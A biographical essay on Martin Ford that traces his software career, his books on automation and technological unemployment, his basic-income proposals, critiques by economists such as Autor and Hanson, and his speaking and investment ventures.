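# Martin Ford: from software entrepreneur to author on automation and AI

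## What did Martin Ford do before writing about automation?

Martin Ford is an American futurist and author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), robots and their effect on jobs. He trained as a computer engineer, ran a small Silicon Valley software company, and in 2009 published the first of his four books. His main subject is technological unemployment, a lasting loss of jobs to machines with too few new ones to replace them. As a remedy, he favours a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. His argument does not depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an excerpt from the 2026 edition of his best-known book, Ford points out that most jobs are narrow, so a program can take one over even if it is useless at everything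 else.

Ford drew notice partly because he said automation put lawyers, radiologists and office workers with degrees at risk, as well as factory workers. In an endorsement on Basic Books' page for *Rise of the Robots* (2026), Lawrence Summers, the Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary, credits Ford with thinking about the area "before most others". The book first came out in 2015, became a New York Times bestseller and won the Financial Times and McKinsey prize for business books.

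### From Data General to a layoff

Tracy Kidder's *The Soul of a New Machine* (1981) inspired Ford to become a computer engineer, according to *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job*, a 2015 interview in the San Jose Mercury News. The book follows engineers at Data General, a Massachusetts company, as they design a new minicomputer, a cabinet-sized machine that many users shared. Ford went to work for Data General in the 1980s, according to the same interview, which mistakenly calls it a microcomputer company. He was about eighteen when the book appeared, since his ages in that interview and in *Imagining a future when machines have all the jobs* (2013), an Associated Press story, suggest he was born in the first half of 1963.

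Ford has a degree in computer engineering from the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and worked as an engineer for four years. He enjoyed the work, he said in Business Today's *Interview with Martin Ford* in 2017, but he wanted to do something broader, so he went back to university for an MBA at UCLA. He then took a finance job at a high-tech company and found the work "very boring". The company was in decline and laid him off after six months. Instead of looking for another job, Ford started a software business.

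Nearly all of this rests on Ford's own word. He repeated the four years of engineering and the MBA on the ModernCTO Podcast's *Confronting the Jobless Future with Martin Ford*, but that is weak confirmation because he is also the original source. The biographies are not much better. Ford's own website and a speaker's profile, Center for Digital Transformation's *Martin Ford*, list the degrees in almost the same phrases. That profile, from 2021 or later, credits him with "over 25 years experience" in computer design and software, the same figure Business Today printed in 2017, so someone was copying an old text. There is no particular reason to doubt the degrees, but several biographies based on one template count as only one source.

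### Solution-Soft

Ford's website and Hachette UK's *Martin Ford*, a publisher's biography, describe him as the founder of a software development firm in Silicon Valley but don't name the firm. The Mercury News identified it as Solution-Soft and listed Ford as founder and chief executive. Ford said he started it in his home in *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, a National Geographic interview with Worrall (2015). In early 2018, he told the podcast host Jacob Morgan that it was a small company that made development tools, mostly for Microsoft Windows. On the ModernCTO Podcast, he called it a "very small company" and said he ran it very successfully for a number of years. His descriptions don't include a headcount or a sales figure.

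The evidence for the products is better because it dates from before Ford had any books to promote. Microsoft's *Solutionsoft* (1997), a page for software developers, quotes "Marty Ford, President of Solutionsoft" on HelpBreeze, a program the company had introduced in 1993. The firm's name is spelled slightly differently, but the president's name and the line of business match.

HelpBreeze was a tool for writing help files, the sets of linked pages that Windows opened when someone using a program in the 1990s asked for help. Somebody at the software company had to write these pages. Microsoft gave away the compiler that built the file, and the viewer came with Windows. An author could type the text and formatting codes into a plain editor, but this was tedious and led to typing errors, so small firms sold programs that inserted the codes. HelpBreeze did this inside Microsoft Word. The author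 laid out pages as they would look to the reader, and the program turned them into both a help file and a printed manual.

By 1997 Microsoft was moving to a newer help format built on web pages, and Ford's company sold an add-in that automatically converted an existing project's links, pop-ups and keywords. A February 2006 software directory entry, *HelpBreeze HTML Help/JavaHelp Edition 3.0e*, lists a later version of HelpBreeze for sale, thirteen years after the first.

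Ford himself sold labour-saving software, which spared technical writers a dull part of their work and helped move instructions from paper to the screen. In another endorsement printed by Basic Books, Kenneth Cukier of The Economist calls Ford an entrepreneur "pioneering many of the trends he uncovers". That description is generous, because an editor for help files is very different from machine learning or robotics. Ford told Worrall that his knowledge of the state of AI came from talking to people who worked in it.

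Ford told Worrall that he founded the company in the early 1990s, when Windows was just becoming important, but three years later he told Morgan that it was the mid-1990s. The earlier date is correct, because the company had a product out in 1993, according to the Microsoft page. It also fits the rest of his career. If Ford finished college at the usual age, around 1985, then four years of engineering, a two-year MBA and six months in finance bring him to about 1991 or 1992.

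Ford kept running his business after he began writing. In the introduction to his first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he describes himself as someone who develops software and runs a high-tech business, and the Mercury News still listed him as chief executive in 2015.

### The disks, the manuals and the firm in Berkeley

Selling software used to take a good deal of manual work. Ford's programs came on CD-ROMs with printed manuals, and people had to make the disks, print the manuals, box them together and deliver them to customers. Ford told Morgan that he had to hire people for this. He told Worrall that as the business grew, he handed the work to a small company in Berkeley, which hired people from different backgrounds.

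Then delivery moved online, and customers who downloaded a program needed no disk, box or driver. If packing one order takes five minutes, to use an invented figure, ten thousand orders take about 833 hours of paid work. Downloads cut that to almost nothing, so the seller can grow tenfold without hiring any packers. The Berkeley company went out of business within a few years of taking on Ford's orders.

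Accounts differ on whose jobs were lost. Ford told Morgan about people he had hired himself, but he told Worrall about workers at the outside firm. The Mercury News wrote that technology and outsourcing had made some of Ford's own workforce obsolete. These accounts are compatible if Ford's company did its own packing at first and outsourced it later. It is less certain why the Berkeley company closed. Ford mentions the closure and the downloads together, and the connection is plausible, but small firms fail for many reasons and the company has left no account of its own.

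The change saved Ford money as an owner, but it also bothered him, according to the Associated Press story. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and most consumers get the money they spend from wages. If every business saves on wages in the same way, he reasoned, there will at some point be "too few viable consumers to power a healthy economy".

Ford saw the jobs disappear, but he had to deduce that last step, the loss of customers, because it didn't happen to his own company. The people who packed boxes in Berkeley were unlikely to buy a Windows help editor, so he lost no customers when they lost their work. He made the general point on the ModernCTO Podcast that a company becomes more profitable when it replaces its staff with machines, and runs short of customers only once the rest of the economy has done the same.

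Ford also based his reasoning on advances in hardware. He told Morgan that he had seen at first hand what Moore's law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips, had meant for computing. The Associated Press put the doubling time at 18 months to two years. Over 25 years, about the span from Ford's first engineering work to his first book, a doubling every two years multiplies computing power nearly 6,000 times, and a doubling every 18 months multiplies it about 100,000 times. Someone who has worked through that growth may well expect equally drastic change in the next 25 years. But that is an extrapolation, and computing power is different from the ability to do a person's job.

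Packing boxes at Ford's small software company became unnecessary because the boxes were no longer needed. His case shows that a kind of work may vanish quickly without robots and without anyone setting out to abolish it. The example is easily overlooked because no machine learned to do the packing. For the same reason, it is a somewhat odd introduction to his later argument, which is mostly about routine jobs, those predictable enough that a person or a program could learn them from a record of past work.

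Ford's experience also came from an industry that suited his argument, because software is information and can be delivered electronically. He pointed out to Morgan that the same thing had happened to music and e-books, which is true, but they are also information, unlike groceries and haircuts. For the effect to spread to the rest of the economy, machines would have to take over physical work and a much wider range of office work, and Ford had not seen such machines in the 1990s. So when he concluded, as he told Business Today, that the effect "would eventually scale across everything", he was making a forecast.

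We also can't tell from one supplier's story where its workers went next or what happened to the money that downloads saved. Ford's company might have kept the money as profit, lowered its prices or hired another programmer. In each case, someone would have had more money to spend, which would support jobs elsewhere, possibly as many as the packing had. Online delivery also needs servers, network cables and people to maintain them. Measuring the net effect requires counting jobs across the economy. US employment was rising as software companies started to move online, and unemployment fell for most of the 1990s, to about 4 percent in 2000. That doesn't prove Ford wrong about the longer run, but it does show that the Berkeley firm could close even while the wider economy was booming.

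Ford told the Associated Press that "the historical argument is compelling," referring to two centuries in which new technology brought more and better jobs. He claims that AI breaks this pattern, but he conceded on the ModernCTO Podcast that economists have reached no consensus and that some "very, very smart people" see no problem at all.

### From the worry to a book

Ford has also given different dates for when he took up the subject. He told Morgan that he wrote *The Lights in the Tunnel* in 2007 and 2008, but he said on the ModernCTO Podcast that he became interested in AI and the economy around 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis. The finished book supports the later date. Its introduction begins with the crisis and mentions that Congress is taking up health-care reform 16 years after the attempt of 1993, so he wrote that passage in 2009. He may have had a draft by 2007, or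 he may have misremembered the date by a year or so when he spoke to Morgan a decade later.

In the introduction, Ford also gives a slightly different origin for the idea. He connects his thinking to the economic crisis and to his work as a software developer, and asks whether advancing technology had made the downturn worse. He mentions the disks and the Berkeley firm in interviews from 2013 to 2018. He told Worrall that this experience had started him thinking, but told Morgan only that it "may be" what did. Probably both accounts are partly true, and the company gave him an example that the crisis made seem urgent.

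Ford at first assumed that economists were already discussing what would happen if machines took over a large share of ordinary jobs, and that they had a plan or at least some suggestions. Instead, he wrote, most of them regarded permanent unemployment from technology as "almost unthinkable".

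## What did Ford's first two books argue, and how did they find readers?

Publishers were no more interested in the subject than economists had been. In *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job*, Ford said that people thought it was "kind of crazy" in 2009 and that he couldn't find a publisher for *The Lights in the Tunnel*. He published it himself on Amazon and sold five copies in the first month, he told Business Today.

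Ford had no marketing budget, so he gave the book away as well as selling it. In the free electronic edition, he asked readers to email the file to friends and said that buying the $12.55 paperback would raise its sales rank, making it more visible to other shoppers. In *The computer engineer who thinks we're doomed*, an early notice on the technology site CNET, Matyszczyk (2009) found the book thoughtful and summed up its forecast as "really bloody terrible". Over several years, bigger outlets such as The Economist and The Washington Post covered it. In *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, Ford (2025) puts total sales at over 10,000 copies. At the first month's pace, selling that many would have taken more than 160 years.

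Those sales gave Ford something to show literary agents. He said on the ModernCTO Podcast that he emailed about a hundred of them and succeeded with only one. He then quickly sold a proposal, and Basic Books published *Rise of the Robots* in 2015.

### The tunnel of lights

The two books share an argument, which Ford introduced in the first with an imaginary simulation. He pictures about a billion points of light drifting through a vast, dark tunnel. Each light is a person who can afford mass-market goods, and its brightness stands for how much money that person has to spend. Screens cover the walls, each one a business advertising its products. When a light touches a carmaker's screen, the light dims a little and the screen brightens, because someone has bought a car. Then lights elsewhere brighten as the carmaker pays its workers.

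Ford next removes the jobs of average people, a few at a time, and their lights dim or go out. The brightest lights grow brighter at first, because business owners keep the wages they no longer pay. But the screens now have fewer lights to attract. Businesses can't return the machines they have bought, so they save money by laying off more people, and eventually the owners' lights fade too.

Ford's tunnel simulation can't show that mass unemployment is coming, because he assumes it from the start. He counts at least 50 to 60 percent of working people as average, and supposes that machines take perhaps 40 or 50 percent of their jobs and that the people who lose them find no other work. He uses the simulation only to explain what he thinks would happen next.

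Ford tests his theory against the slave states of the American South, where planters relied on unpaid labour and most other people were poor. That economy lasted for more than two hundred years, which seems to count against him. He answers that cotton exports brought in money from outside, whereas the world as a whole has nobody to export to. He gave a similar answer in 2018, when the podcast host Morgan brought up a study that found robots had had almost no effect on the number of jobs in Germany. Ford said that countries like Germany and Japan can sell their extra output abroad. That is a reasonable point about exporters, but it makes his theory hard to test on any one country, since they all trade.

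### From routine jobs to missing customers

Ford defends his assumption about jobs by arguing that a job's risk depends on how routine it is, and that education offers little protection. His first book compares a radiologist with a housekeeper. The radiologist trains for at least thirteen years after high school, then examines standardised images on a screen, which a program could do without any moving parts. The housekeeper needs no formal education, but a robot that tidied a home would have to recognise a pair of sunglasses whether open, folded or upside down, and put them in their case.

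Partial automation is also more useful in radiology. Ford writes that if software does 20 percent of the work, a hospital can do without one radiologist in five. This holds only if the number of scans stays the same, but Ford noted that it was growing, and doctors may order more scans if each one costs less.

People who lose routine jobs have usually found others in another sector. As machines replaced farm workers, people moved to factories and later to services, where about 90 percent of Americans now work, by the estimate Ford gave Morgan. He expects AI to be different because it is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, nearly every industry uses. If it reaches shops, offices and warehouses at the same time, displaced workers will have no unaffected sector to move to.

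The standard economic answer is that automation makes goods cheaper, so consumers have money left to spend on other things, including at businesses that need a lot of staff. Ford agrees that this has worked so far. But he points out that sales per employee vary widely, and his 2009 figures were $59,000 at McDonald's and $1,081,000 at Google. An extra million dollars of sales therefore supports about seventeen jobs at McDonald's and one at Google. Ford argues that once sales per employee at restaurants and shops start to resemble Google's, the economy passes a tipping point, and businesses meet new demand by buying machines. He guessed in 2009 that the economy was already somewhere near that point.

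Ford also doubts that new kinds of work will fill the gap. He listed every US occupation with at least a million workers in 2006, which together covered 38 percent of employment. By his reckoning, fast food was the only work on the list that could not have existed in 1930. The million-worker cutoff favours his case, because new occupations start small and would fall in the other 62 percent.

Governments usually offer retraining. Ford told Business Today that this worked when machines replaced manual labor, because education moved people into mental work, but that software is now automating mental work too. In *Rise of the Robots*, he compares the range of job skills to a pyramid, with little room at the top. The skilled trades are harder to automate, but they can't absorb everyone either. If young people who would have gone to college become plumbers instead, they push out others who would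 have been plumbers.

The last step is the loss of demand. People without wages buy less, and people who expect to lose theirs start saving, so sales may fall well before most of the machines arrive. Ford thinks ordinary government stimulus would do little at that point, because frightened households would save that money too.

### Ten firms: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Ten firms each pay 100 in wages and have no other costs. The workers spend all their wages evenly across the firms, so each firm takes in 100 and breaks even.

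Suppose one of ten firms automates and cuts its wage bill by 90. It loses only 9 in sales, because its former workers did a tenth of their shopping there. If all ten firms do the same, each loses as much in sales as it saves in wages.

| What happens | Wages one firm pays | Its sales | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm automates | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only this firm automates | 10 | 91 | 81 |
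| All ten automate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All automate except this firm | 100 | 19 | −81 |

A firm is 81 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. But when they all automate, none makes a profit, and sales have fallen by nine tenths. On the ModernCTO Podcast, Ford compared the problem to overfishing, where a crew that stays in port doesn't save the fish because other boats catch them. That is why he wants the government to step in.

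The example leaves out what owners do with the money they save. If all ten firms automate and the owners spend the whole 900 they save at the same firms, total spending is back to 1,000 and each firm sells 100 again. Income is far more unequal, but demand hasn't fallen. Lower prices, new jobs and investment in new businesses could also make up for some of the lost wages. So Ford goes too far when he writes in his first book that decline is "mathematically inescapable" without enough consumers, because the outcome depends on how much of the saved money people spend.

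Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made much the same objection in 2009, arguing that producers can make what the rich want, so even extreme inequality need not cause a collapse. Ford (2009) replied in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong about economic growth given machine* by imagining a sudden breakthrough that pushes unemployment to 20 percent. He asked how the financial system would survive if homeowners who expected never to work again stopped paying their mortgages. Hanson accepted that a sudden change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall.

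Ford also addresses the other omissions. In the book, he writes that a seller with an hour to sell $50 phones would do better with a thousand ordinary people than with Bill Gates and Warren Buffett. He also argues that businesses won't invest unless they expect customers. On lower prices, he told Hanson that even if shopping at Wal-Mart were free, many low-paid workers would still struggle to pay for housing and health care.

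The phone example shows that phone makers would suffer, but rich people can buy other things, such as yachts, which also take workers to build. Ford is more convincing about the short run, since factories can't switch from phones to yachts overnight and debts still fall due in the meantime. Hanson has the better case about the long run, but even if he is right about production, people without wages couldn't buy what the economy produces.

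### What *Rise of the Robots* added

Ford wrote the second book to extend the argument and reach more readers. By then he also had better examples. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and deep learning, a method in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data, had greatly improved image recognition. In an interview about the book with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, Ford described software that reviewed legal documents and wrote news stories, and a machine that could make about 400 hamburgers an hour.

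Driverless cars surprised Ford. He told the Mercury News that he had "talked about an autonomous car" in 2009 and that it had arrived within a year, but he told Knowledge at Wharton that he had never imagined such cars would be feasible any time soon. His first book fits the second account better, because it lists truck drivers among the workers whose jobs are hardest to automate.

The 2015 argument also relied less on a future wave of unemployment. Ford pointed out that US wages had stagnated for decades while productivity, or output per hour, kept rising, and he considered technology one of the main causes. On this view, automation can hurt workers who still have jobs. Households also faced soaring bills for health care and education, which he said information technology had not yet made cheaper. He warned of "techno-feudalism", in which a tiny elite lives behind gates while most people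 have no work. Hanson had thought a similar economy possible, but Ford still doubted that it could last without a mass market.

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Barbara Ehrenreich wrote in the New York Times that Ford had "skillfully chronicled" the human effects of automation, and the Los Angeles Times reviewer thought it better than *The Lights in the Tunnel*. Edward Luce of the Financial Times found it "disturbingly persuasive". The Guardian's reviewer also recommended it, but said it became more speculative as it went on and might overstate the danger. In Reason magazine, Hanson argued that demographics, regulation and changes in how firms organise work might explain the labour-market trends Ford used as evidence. This objection is serious because wages and productivity can diverge for several reasons at once.

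In November 2015, *Rise of the Robots* won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award, worth £30,000. The seven judges, including the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, chose it over five other finalists, among them *Misbehaving* by the economist Richard Thaler. Some judges disagreed with Ford's solutions, but none questioned the force of his argument, according to a Financial Times report quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* Ford writes on his website that the book has appeared in more than 20 languages. A revised edition followed in 2026.

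### The economists' case for more work

The MIT economist David Autor published a strong case against this kind of forecast in the same year. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) tried to explain why automation had not wiped out most jobs over the decades and centuries. He agrees that machines replace labour, which is usually why people buy them. But he argues that machines also make the remaining human work more productive and raise output in ways that increase the demand for workers. He says commentators tend to overstate how much machines replace labour and ignore these other effects.

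If a computer does six of an office worker's ten tasks, the worker can spend the whole day on the other four and handle more customers. The firm may then need fewer people, or it may cut its prices, win more business and hire. Autor argues that computers take over tasks that a programmer can write down as rules, and that this makes problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable.

Morgan gave Ford two examples that fit this account. A McDonald's executive had told him that some restaurants hired more staff after installing ordering kiosks, because employees now brought food to tables. Accenture, a consulting firm, had automated 10,000 finance jobs and retrained the people who held them. Both stories come from company executives, who had good reason to present automation favorably. Ford replied that a rival chain could automate more fully and undercut McDonald's on price, and that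 someone suited to repetitive work might struggle to become an adviser to clients.

His main reply is that people will always want new things, including some nobody can yet imagine, but machines may do most of the work of supplying them. "There are no jobs delivering tweets," he told Morgan. Social media and video games employ people to write software and produce content, but he doubted that such work could support a US workforce of about 140 million people, most with average skills.

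Autor's history can't rule out machines that learn the new tasks as quickly as the old ones. Ford has shown that such machines would break the historical pattern, but not when they will arrive. He wrote in 2009 that if he turned out to be wrong, he had most likely misjudged the timing. That is candid, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because in any year without mass unemployment, it could still be on its way.

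### A basic income with incentives

Ford's remedy is to separate income from work. In the first book he imagines an economy with 75 percent unemployment, in which the state pays people to do things that benefit society. Education would count most, followed by community work and care for the environment. People might earn money by reading books, with software testing them on each one. A National Incentives Board would adjust the payments, much as the Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates.

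He later simplified this into a basic income for everyone, with extra pay for those who finish school. He told Morgan that without the extra pay, teenagers who expected a basic income and no good job might see little reason to graduate. In *Rise of the Robots*, he also argues that a guaranteed income would make people more willing to take risks such as starting a business.

Taxes would replace the lost wages. In Ford's 2009 example, a product costs $100 to make, including $40 in wages. Automation cuts the wages to $10 and other costs by $10, so the product now costs $60. A new $30 tax recovers the lost wages and brings the cost to $90. The firm still saves $10, so it has a reason to automate, and the $30 goes to people who can spend it. On the ModernCTO Podcast, Ford preferred a general tax on business profits to a tax on robots, because robots are hard to define.

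Ford would start with a very low, perhaps token, payment and raise it as the problem became more evident. He also expects governments to act only in a crisis, as the United States did when it created Social Security during the Great Depression. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because a token payment would do little in a slump, and he warned in 2009 that introducing an income guarantee during one would be extraordinarily difficult and expensive. He was somewhat encouraged by how quickly the US government sent out stimulus payments during the pandemic.

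The main alternative he considers is a job guarantee, under which the government hires anyone who can't find work. Ford thinks it would cost far more than sending people money, because the state would have to invent the jobs and supervise the workers. He argues that much of the work would be pointless, and that good government wages might draw people away from productive private jobs. A job guarantee would also fail some of those who need help most, such as homeless people who can't hold down a job.

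Some supporters of a basic income object to Ford's incentives and insist that the payment should be unconditional. He told Business Today that this was "almost like a religion to them" and that incentives would make the idea more acceptable to conservatives. But the objection has force, partly because of what he says about job guarantees. Someone has to check who has earned the extra money, and the people who miss out are likely to include those with the most troubled lives. His argument about demand doesn't justify paying graduates more either, since a shop gains as much when a dropout spends a dollar. Ford's defence is that everyone would get the minimum whatever they did. That works only if people can live on the minimum. Otherwise, they would have to finish school to get by.

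## What work did Ford do as a speaker, adviser and commentator?

After *Rise of the Robots* became a bestseller, Ford signed with a speaking agency and went on to visit more than thirty countries, he said on the ModernCTO Podcast. By early 2018, talks took up 60 to 70 percent of his working time, he told Morgan. He also helped a French bank set up an investment fund and became a director of a company that extracts water from air. He had begun writing articles on automation earlier, when few people had heard of him.

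### Articles and films

In June 2010, US unemployment was above 9 percent. In *What if there's no fix for high unemployment?*, Ford (2010) wrote in Fortune that it might stay high for years because employers no longer wanted many of the skills that experienced workers had. He also projected that if computing power kept doubling every two years, about 32 times as much would be available for automating jobs by 2020.

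Unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent by early 2018, and Ford admitted to Morgan that the economic situation was "more murky" than the technology. He still thought the economy was behaving strangely, with little inflation and "interest rates at zero". He was wrong about interest rates, since the Federal Reserve had already raised its main rate above 1 percent.

In 2011, Ford wrote in another Fortune article, which CBS News quoted, that he expected the technology behind IBM's Watson to compete for both high-skill and low-skill jobs. That November, in *Automating Toward A Jobless Economy*, Ford (2011) acknowledged that most economists thought his tipping point was speculative. He replied that stagnant wages, rising inequality and consumers living on debt gave "ample reason to speculate", and worried that a rigorous analysis might come too late to help.

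In July 2013, Ford wrote for computer scientists in *Could Artificial Intelligence Create an Unemployment Crisis?*, published in Communications of the ACM, a leading journal in their field. His blog post *Could Robots and Automation cause an Unemployment Crisis* (Ford, 2013) summarizes the article as his usual argument about routine work, adding that machines are also getting better at learning new skills.

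In a New York Times article in June 2015, Ford warned that factory robots would make it harder for China to build an economy driven by its own consumers. China was a good test case for his theory about demand because it was trying to rely less on exports, which he thought protected Germany and Japan. In The Guardian in February 2017, he reversed his 2009 view of truck drivers and wrote that driverless trucks threatened one of the most common jobs in the United States.

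Ford also appeared in several documentaries, including *The Future of Work and Death* (2016) and HBO's *The Truth About Killer Robots* (2018), and in a CBS News feature, "Automation Nation" (2017).

### On the lecture circuit

Ford's website lists talks to a Goldman Sachs technology conference in Hong Kong, the Swedish Bar Association, the Virginia Military Institute and the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in Sydney. He usually speaks for 40 to 45 minutes and doesn't rehearse. His fee isn't public, and Gotham Artists' *Martin Ford Speaker Profile* tells customers to ask for a price.

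When Ford visited Michigan Technological University in September 2017, he told the university's interviewer that audiences most often asked whether they would lose their jobs and what would happen to their children's jobs. He also said researchers should explain their work to policymakers because they understood it best. He said that as a futurist he tried to draw attention to problems other people weren't anticipating yet.

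Ford found new material on his travels, because companies often exhibit their products at the conferences where he speaks. He told Morgan about hospital robots that prepare medicines and software that answers customers' questions. He thought call centres were especially exposed to automation because perhaps 80 percent of calls concern 20 percent of the issues, so a program that handles only the most common questions could take most of the calls. Lawyers had told him about software that analysed contracts and even drafted them.

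In this way Ford could learn what was technically possible, but exhibitors choose what to show and have a product to sell. A visitor also can't learn from a good demonstration how many customers have bought the machine, or whether those customers employ fewer people as a result.

### The White House conversation

On July 5, 2016, Denis McDonough, President Obama's chief of staff, discussed automation with Ford and Robin Chase, a co-founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar. The White House streamed the conversation on Facebook Live. According to FedScoop's *White House*, the conversation was a preview of the last of four AI workshops the administration was holding that summer.

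MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Ford said there were "fantastic things to be very excited about". For example, he expected AI to become essential for defending against cyberattacks. But he repeated his warning about routine work and said that inequality would keep growing. When McDonough asked about machines that might endanger humanity, Ford said he thought this wasn't a worry for the "near or intermediate future", since most AI systems did only specialised tasks, but he wouldn't dismiss the idea just because it came from science fiction.

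Both guests favoured a basic income. Chase wanted one soon, to protect people who move between short-term jobs. Ford wanted one eventually but conceded that it was "pretty much off the table" in American politics, according to BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income. He suggested that the country needed a second strategy in the meantime that worked within society as it was. He added that a basic income would let people do valuable things that nobody would pay them for.

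McDonough wasn't persuaded. He was interested in what Finland would learn from its planned trial, but he preferred to improve existing welfare programs and teach more computer science in schools. So Bedard (2016), in *White House warned of ‘labor collapse’ from robots*, overstated the White House's openness to a basic income when he wrote that it had "entertained consideration" of one. BIEN's article called the discussion a breakthrough for the movement, which is fair only in that the subject had come up at a White House event.

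McDonough and Ford also differed over education. McDonough cited an official estimate that jobs paying less than $20 an hour had an 83 percent chance of automation (MeriTalk rounded this to 80). The White House's *Automation and its impact on our jobs* (2016) concluded that Americans needed training for better-paid jobs, which were less likely to be automated. Ford had argued for years that a degree offered little protection. The estimate doesn't settle the matter, because it gave a probability for each group of jobs but no date, and low-paid jobs could well go first and better-paid ones later. Training is a good answer if the better jobs last long enough for people to qualify and have a career in them.

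The White House event was a public discussion, and Ford's own website lists it among his speaking engagements. His publicity sometimes presents his contact with government as more substantial. One booking agency's profile, for example, credits him with "advising government bodies".

### Fourteen minutes at TED

In April 2017 Ford gave a talk in Vancouver for TED, which runs conferences of short talks and publishes them online. It took more preparation than his usual engagements. TED's staff contacted him several months ahead and had him rehearse on a conference call while a group watched and criticised. He had to plan the talk almost word for word to fit the time. TED published the recording, which lasts 14 minutes and 24 seconds, that October.

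In *How we'll earn money in a future without jobs*, Ford (2017) began with evidence against his own position. In March 1964, a group that included two Nobel laureates warned President Lyndon Johnson, in a report called *The Triple Revolution*, that industrial automation was about to put millions of people out of work. More than fifty years later, that hadn't happened. Ford accepted that such alarms had always been false, and that the new jobs had generally been safer, more interesting and better paid than the old ones.

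But this wasn't true for horses, he said. Cars, trucks and tractors took their work, and no new work replaced it. People have done better because they can learn and adapt, but now machines are beginning to learn too. He added that computing power had doubled about thirty times since the late 1950s, a roughly billionfold increase.

His best example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten top players at the board game Go. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so a computer can't win by checking them all. Expert players often can't explain their moves. Ford said he would have expected such intuitive work to be safe from automation, but AlphaGo made him doubt that anyone could draw a fixed line between safe jobs and threatened ones.

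This is a stronger reply to Autor than Ford's usual point about routine work, because AlphaGo learned from examples and practice, and no programmer could have written down rules for playing Go that well. But Go is unusually easy to practise. The rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times without harming anyone. A nurse or a manager has none of these advantages, so a win at Go is weak evidence of how soon machines could do their jobs.

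The talk's main claim was the familiar one that society will need a basic income, which Ford called a place to start. He also used the talk to explain why successful people should care about everyone else's income. He said that if Steve Jobs were alone on an island, Jobs would be gathering coconuts like anybody else, because he would have no market for his talents. The example shows that Jobs needed customers, but not how many of them had to be ordinary wage earners.

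The talk had 1.7 or 1.8 million views by early 2018, which Ford thought was quite a few people, "assuming they watched the whole thing". A December 2024 copy of the talk's page shows 3,167,458 views, so more than half came in the first few months online. Champions Speakers, another booking agency, claims over four million, but Hachette's 2026 biography of Ford gives more than three million, which is closer to the December 2024 count.

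### The *Rise of the Robots* fund

Ford spent several months working with the French bank Société Générale on an exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that trades on a stock exchange like a single share. In *New AI and Robotics ETF*, Ford (2018) announced that the fund had started trading on September 18, 2018, in London, Germany and Italy. The bank's subsidiary Lyxor ran it as the Lyxor Robotics & AI fund. It followed a list of companies called the Rise of the Robots index.

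The bank's researchers first picked out 210 companies involved in robotics, automation and AI, according to ETF Strategy's *Lyxor launches ‘Rise of the Robots’ ETF* (2018). A formula then scored each company on the share of sales revenue it spent on research and development, the profit it earned on invested capital, and its sales growth. The index included the 150 highest-scoring companies and gave more weight to those with higher scores. US companies made up 55 percent of the index and Japanese ones 12.5 percent. Investors paid 0.40 percent a year, the same as a larger rival fund from iShares charged and half what another from L&G did.

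The formula kept five out of every seven candidates, so much of the selection happened when the researchers drew up their first list. They interpreted the theme broadly. Lyxor ETF's *Future-Proof Your Portfolio with a Robotics & AI ETF*, a paid advertisement, named Netflix, TripAdvisor and Alibaba among the holdings because they used AI to recommend films, match travellers with reviews or manage stock. Ford liked this approach and said that including companies that would benefit from AI, as well as those that made it, gave investors more diversification.

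Ford's part is less clear. He wrote that he had worked with the bank "to create" the index and the fund, and his website calls him the index's "consulting artificial intelligence expert". ETF Strategy described the index as the bank's creation, "based on the work of" Ford. ETF Stream credited the bank's research team with the shortlist. Ford seems to have contributed advice and the title of his book, while the bank's staff picked the shares using their formula.

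Ford expects businesses to run out of customers, but he could help sell shares in them without contradicting himself, because in his theory companies that automate early do very well until the rest of the economy catches up. An investor who agreed with Ford could still buy the fund, as long as they sold it in time.

The link with his book doesn't seem to have lasted. Lyxor's *Key Information Document* later called the fund "Lyxor MSCI Robotics & AI ESG Filtered", which suggests that it had switched to an MSCI index. Ford's website still mentioned his role with the original index in August 2026.

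Speaking fees and the fund gave Ford a commercial interest in automation. Companies have more reason to book a speaker on automation when they are worried about it, and a robotics fund is easier to sell when investors expect robots to spread. The Lavin Agency's *A.I. Expert Martin Ford Explains* promoted his keynote about the robotics revolution for investors and managers. In its profile of Ford, the agency also claims that the fund has "continuously outperformed the competition", but gives no figures. But Ford published his main argument in 2009, in a book he was also giving away, years before he had an agency or a fund. This income therefore can't explain why he came to believe the argument, although it gave him a reason to keep talking about it.

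### Water from air

Ford's other venture, Genesis Systems, was not directly related to AI. The company's *2017 Global Water Summit* describes him as a director who joined in 2016. Steinmetz (2020) writes in *Sky’s the limit — and answer — for Genesis Systems’ atmospheric water generators* that Shannon and David Stuckenberg founded it in 2017. Ford may have joined them before they formally set up the company, or one of the dates may be wrong.

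Ford gave a keynote on water at a conference in Madrid on April 24, 2017. The next day he was at TED in Vancouver to talk about jobs, though Genesis Systems again described him there as its director. He told Morgan that he flew in from Europe for the talk and went straight back, which fits these dates.

Ford told Morgan that he enjoyed working on "something that's very tangible", because he thought Silicon Valley paid too much attention to social media. Genesis wanted to supply water to very dry places where desalinating seawater wasn't an option. Ford gave Saudi Arabia as an example, which was a poor choice because the country is the world's largest producer of desalinated water. The argument makes more sense for places far from the coast.

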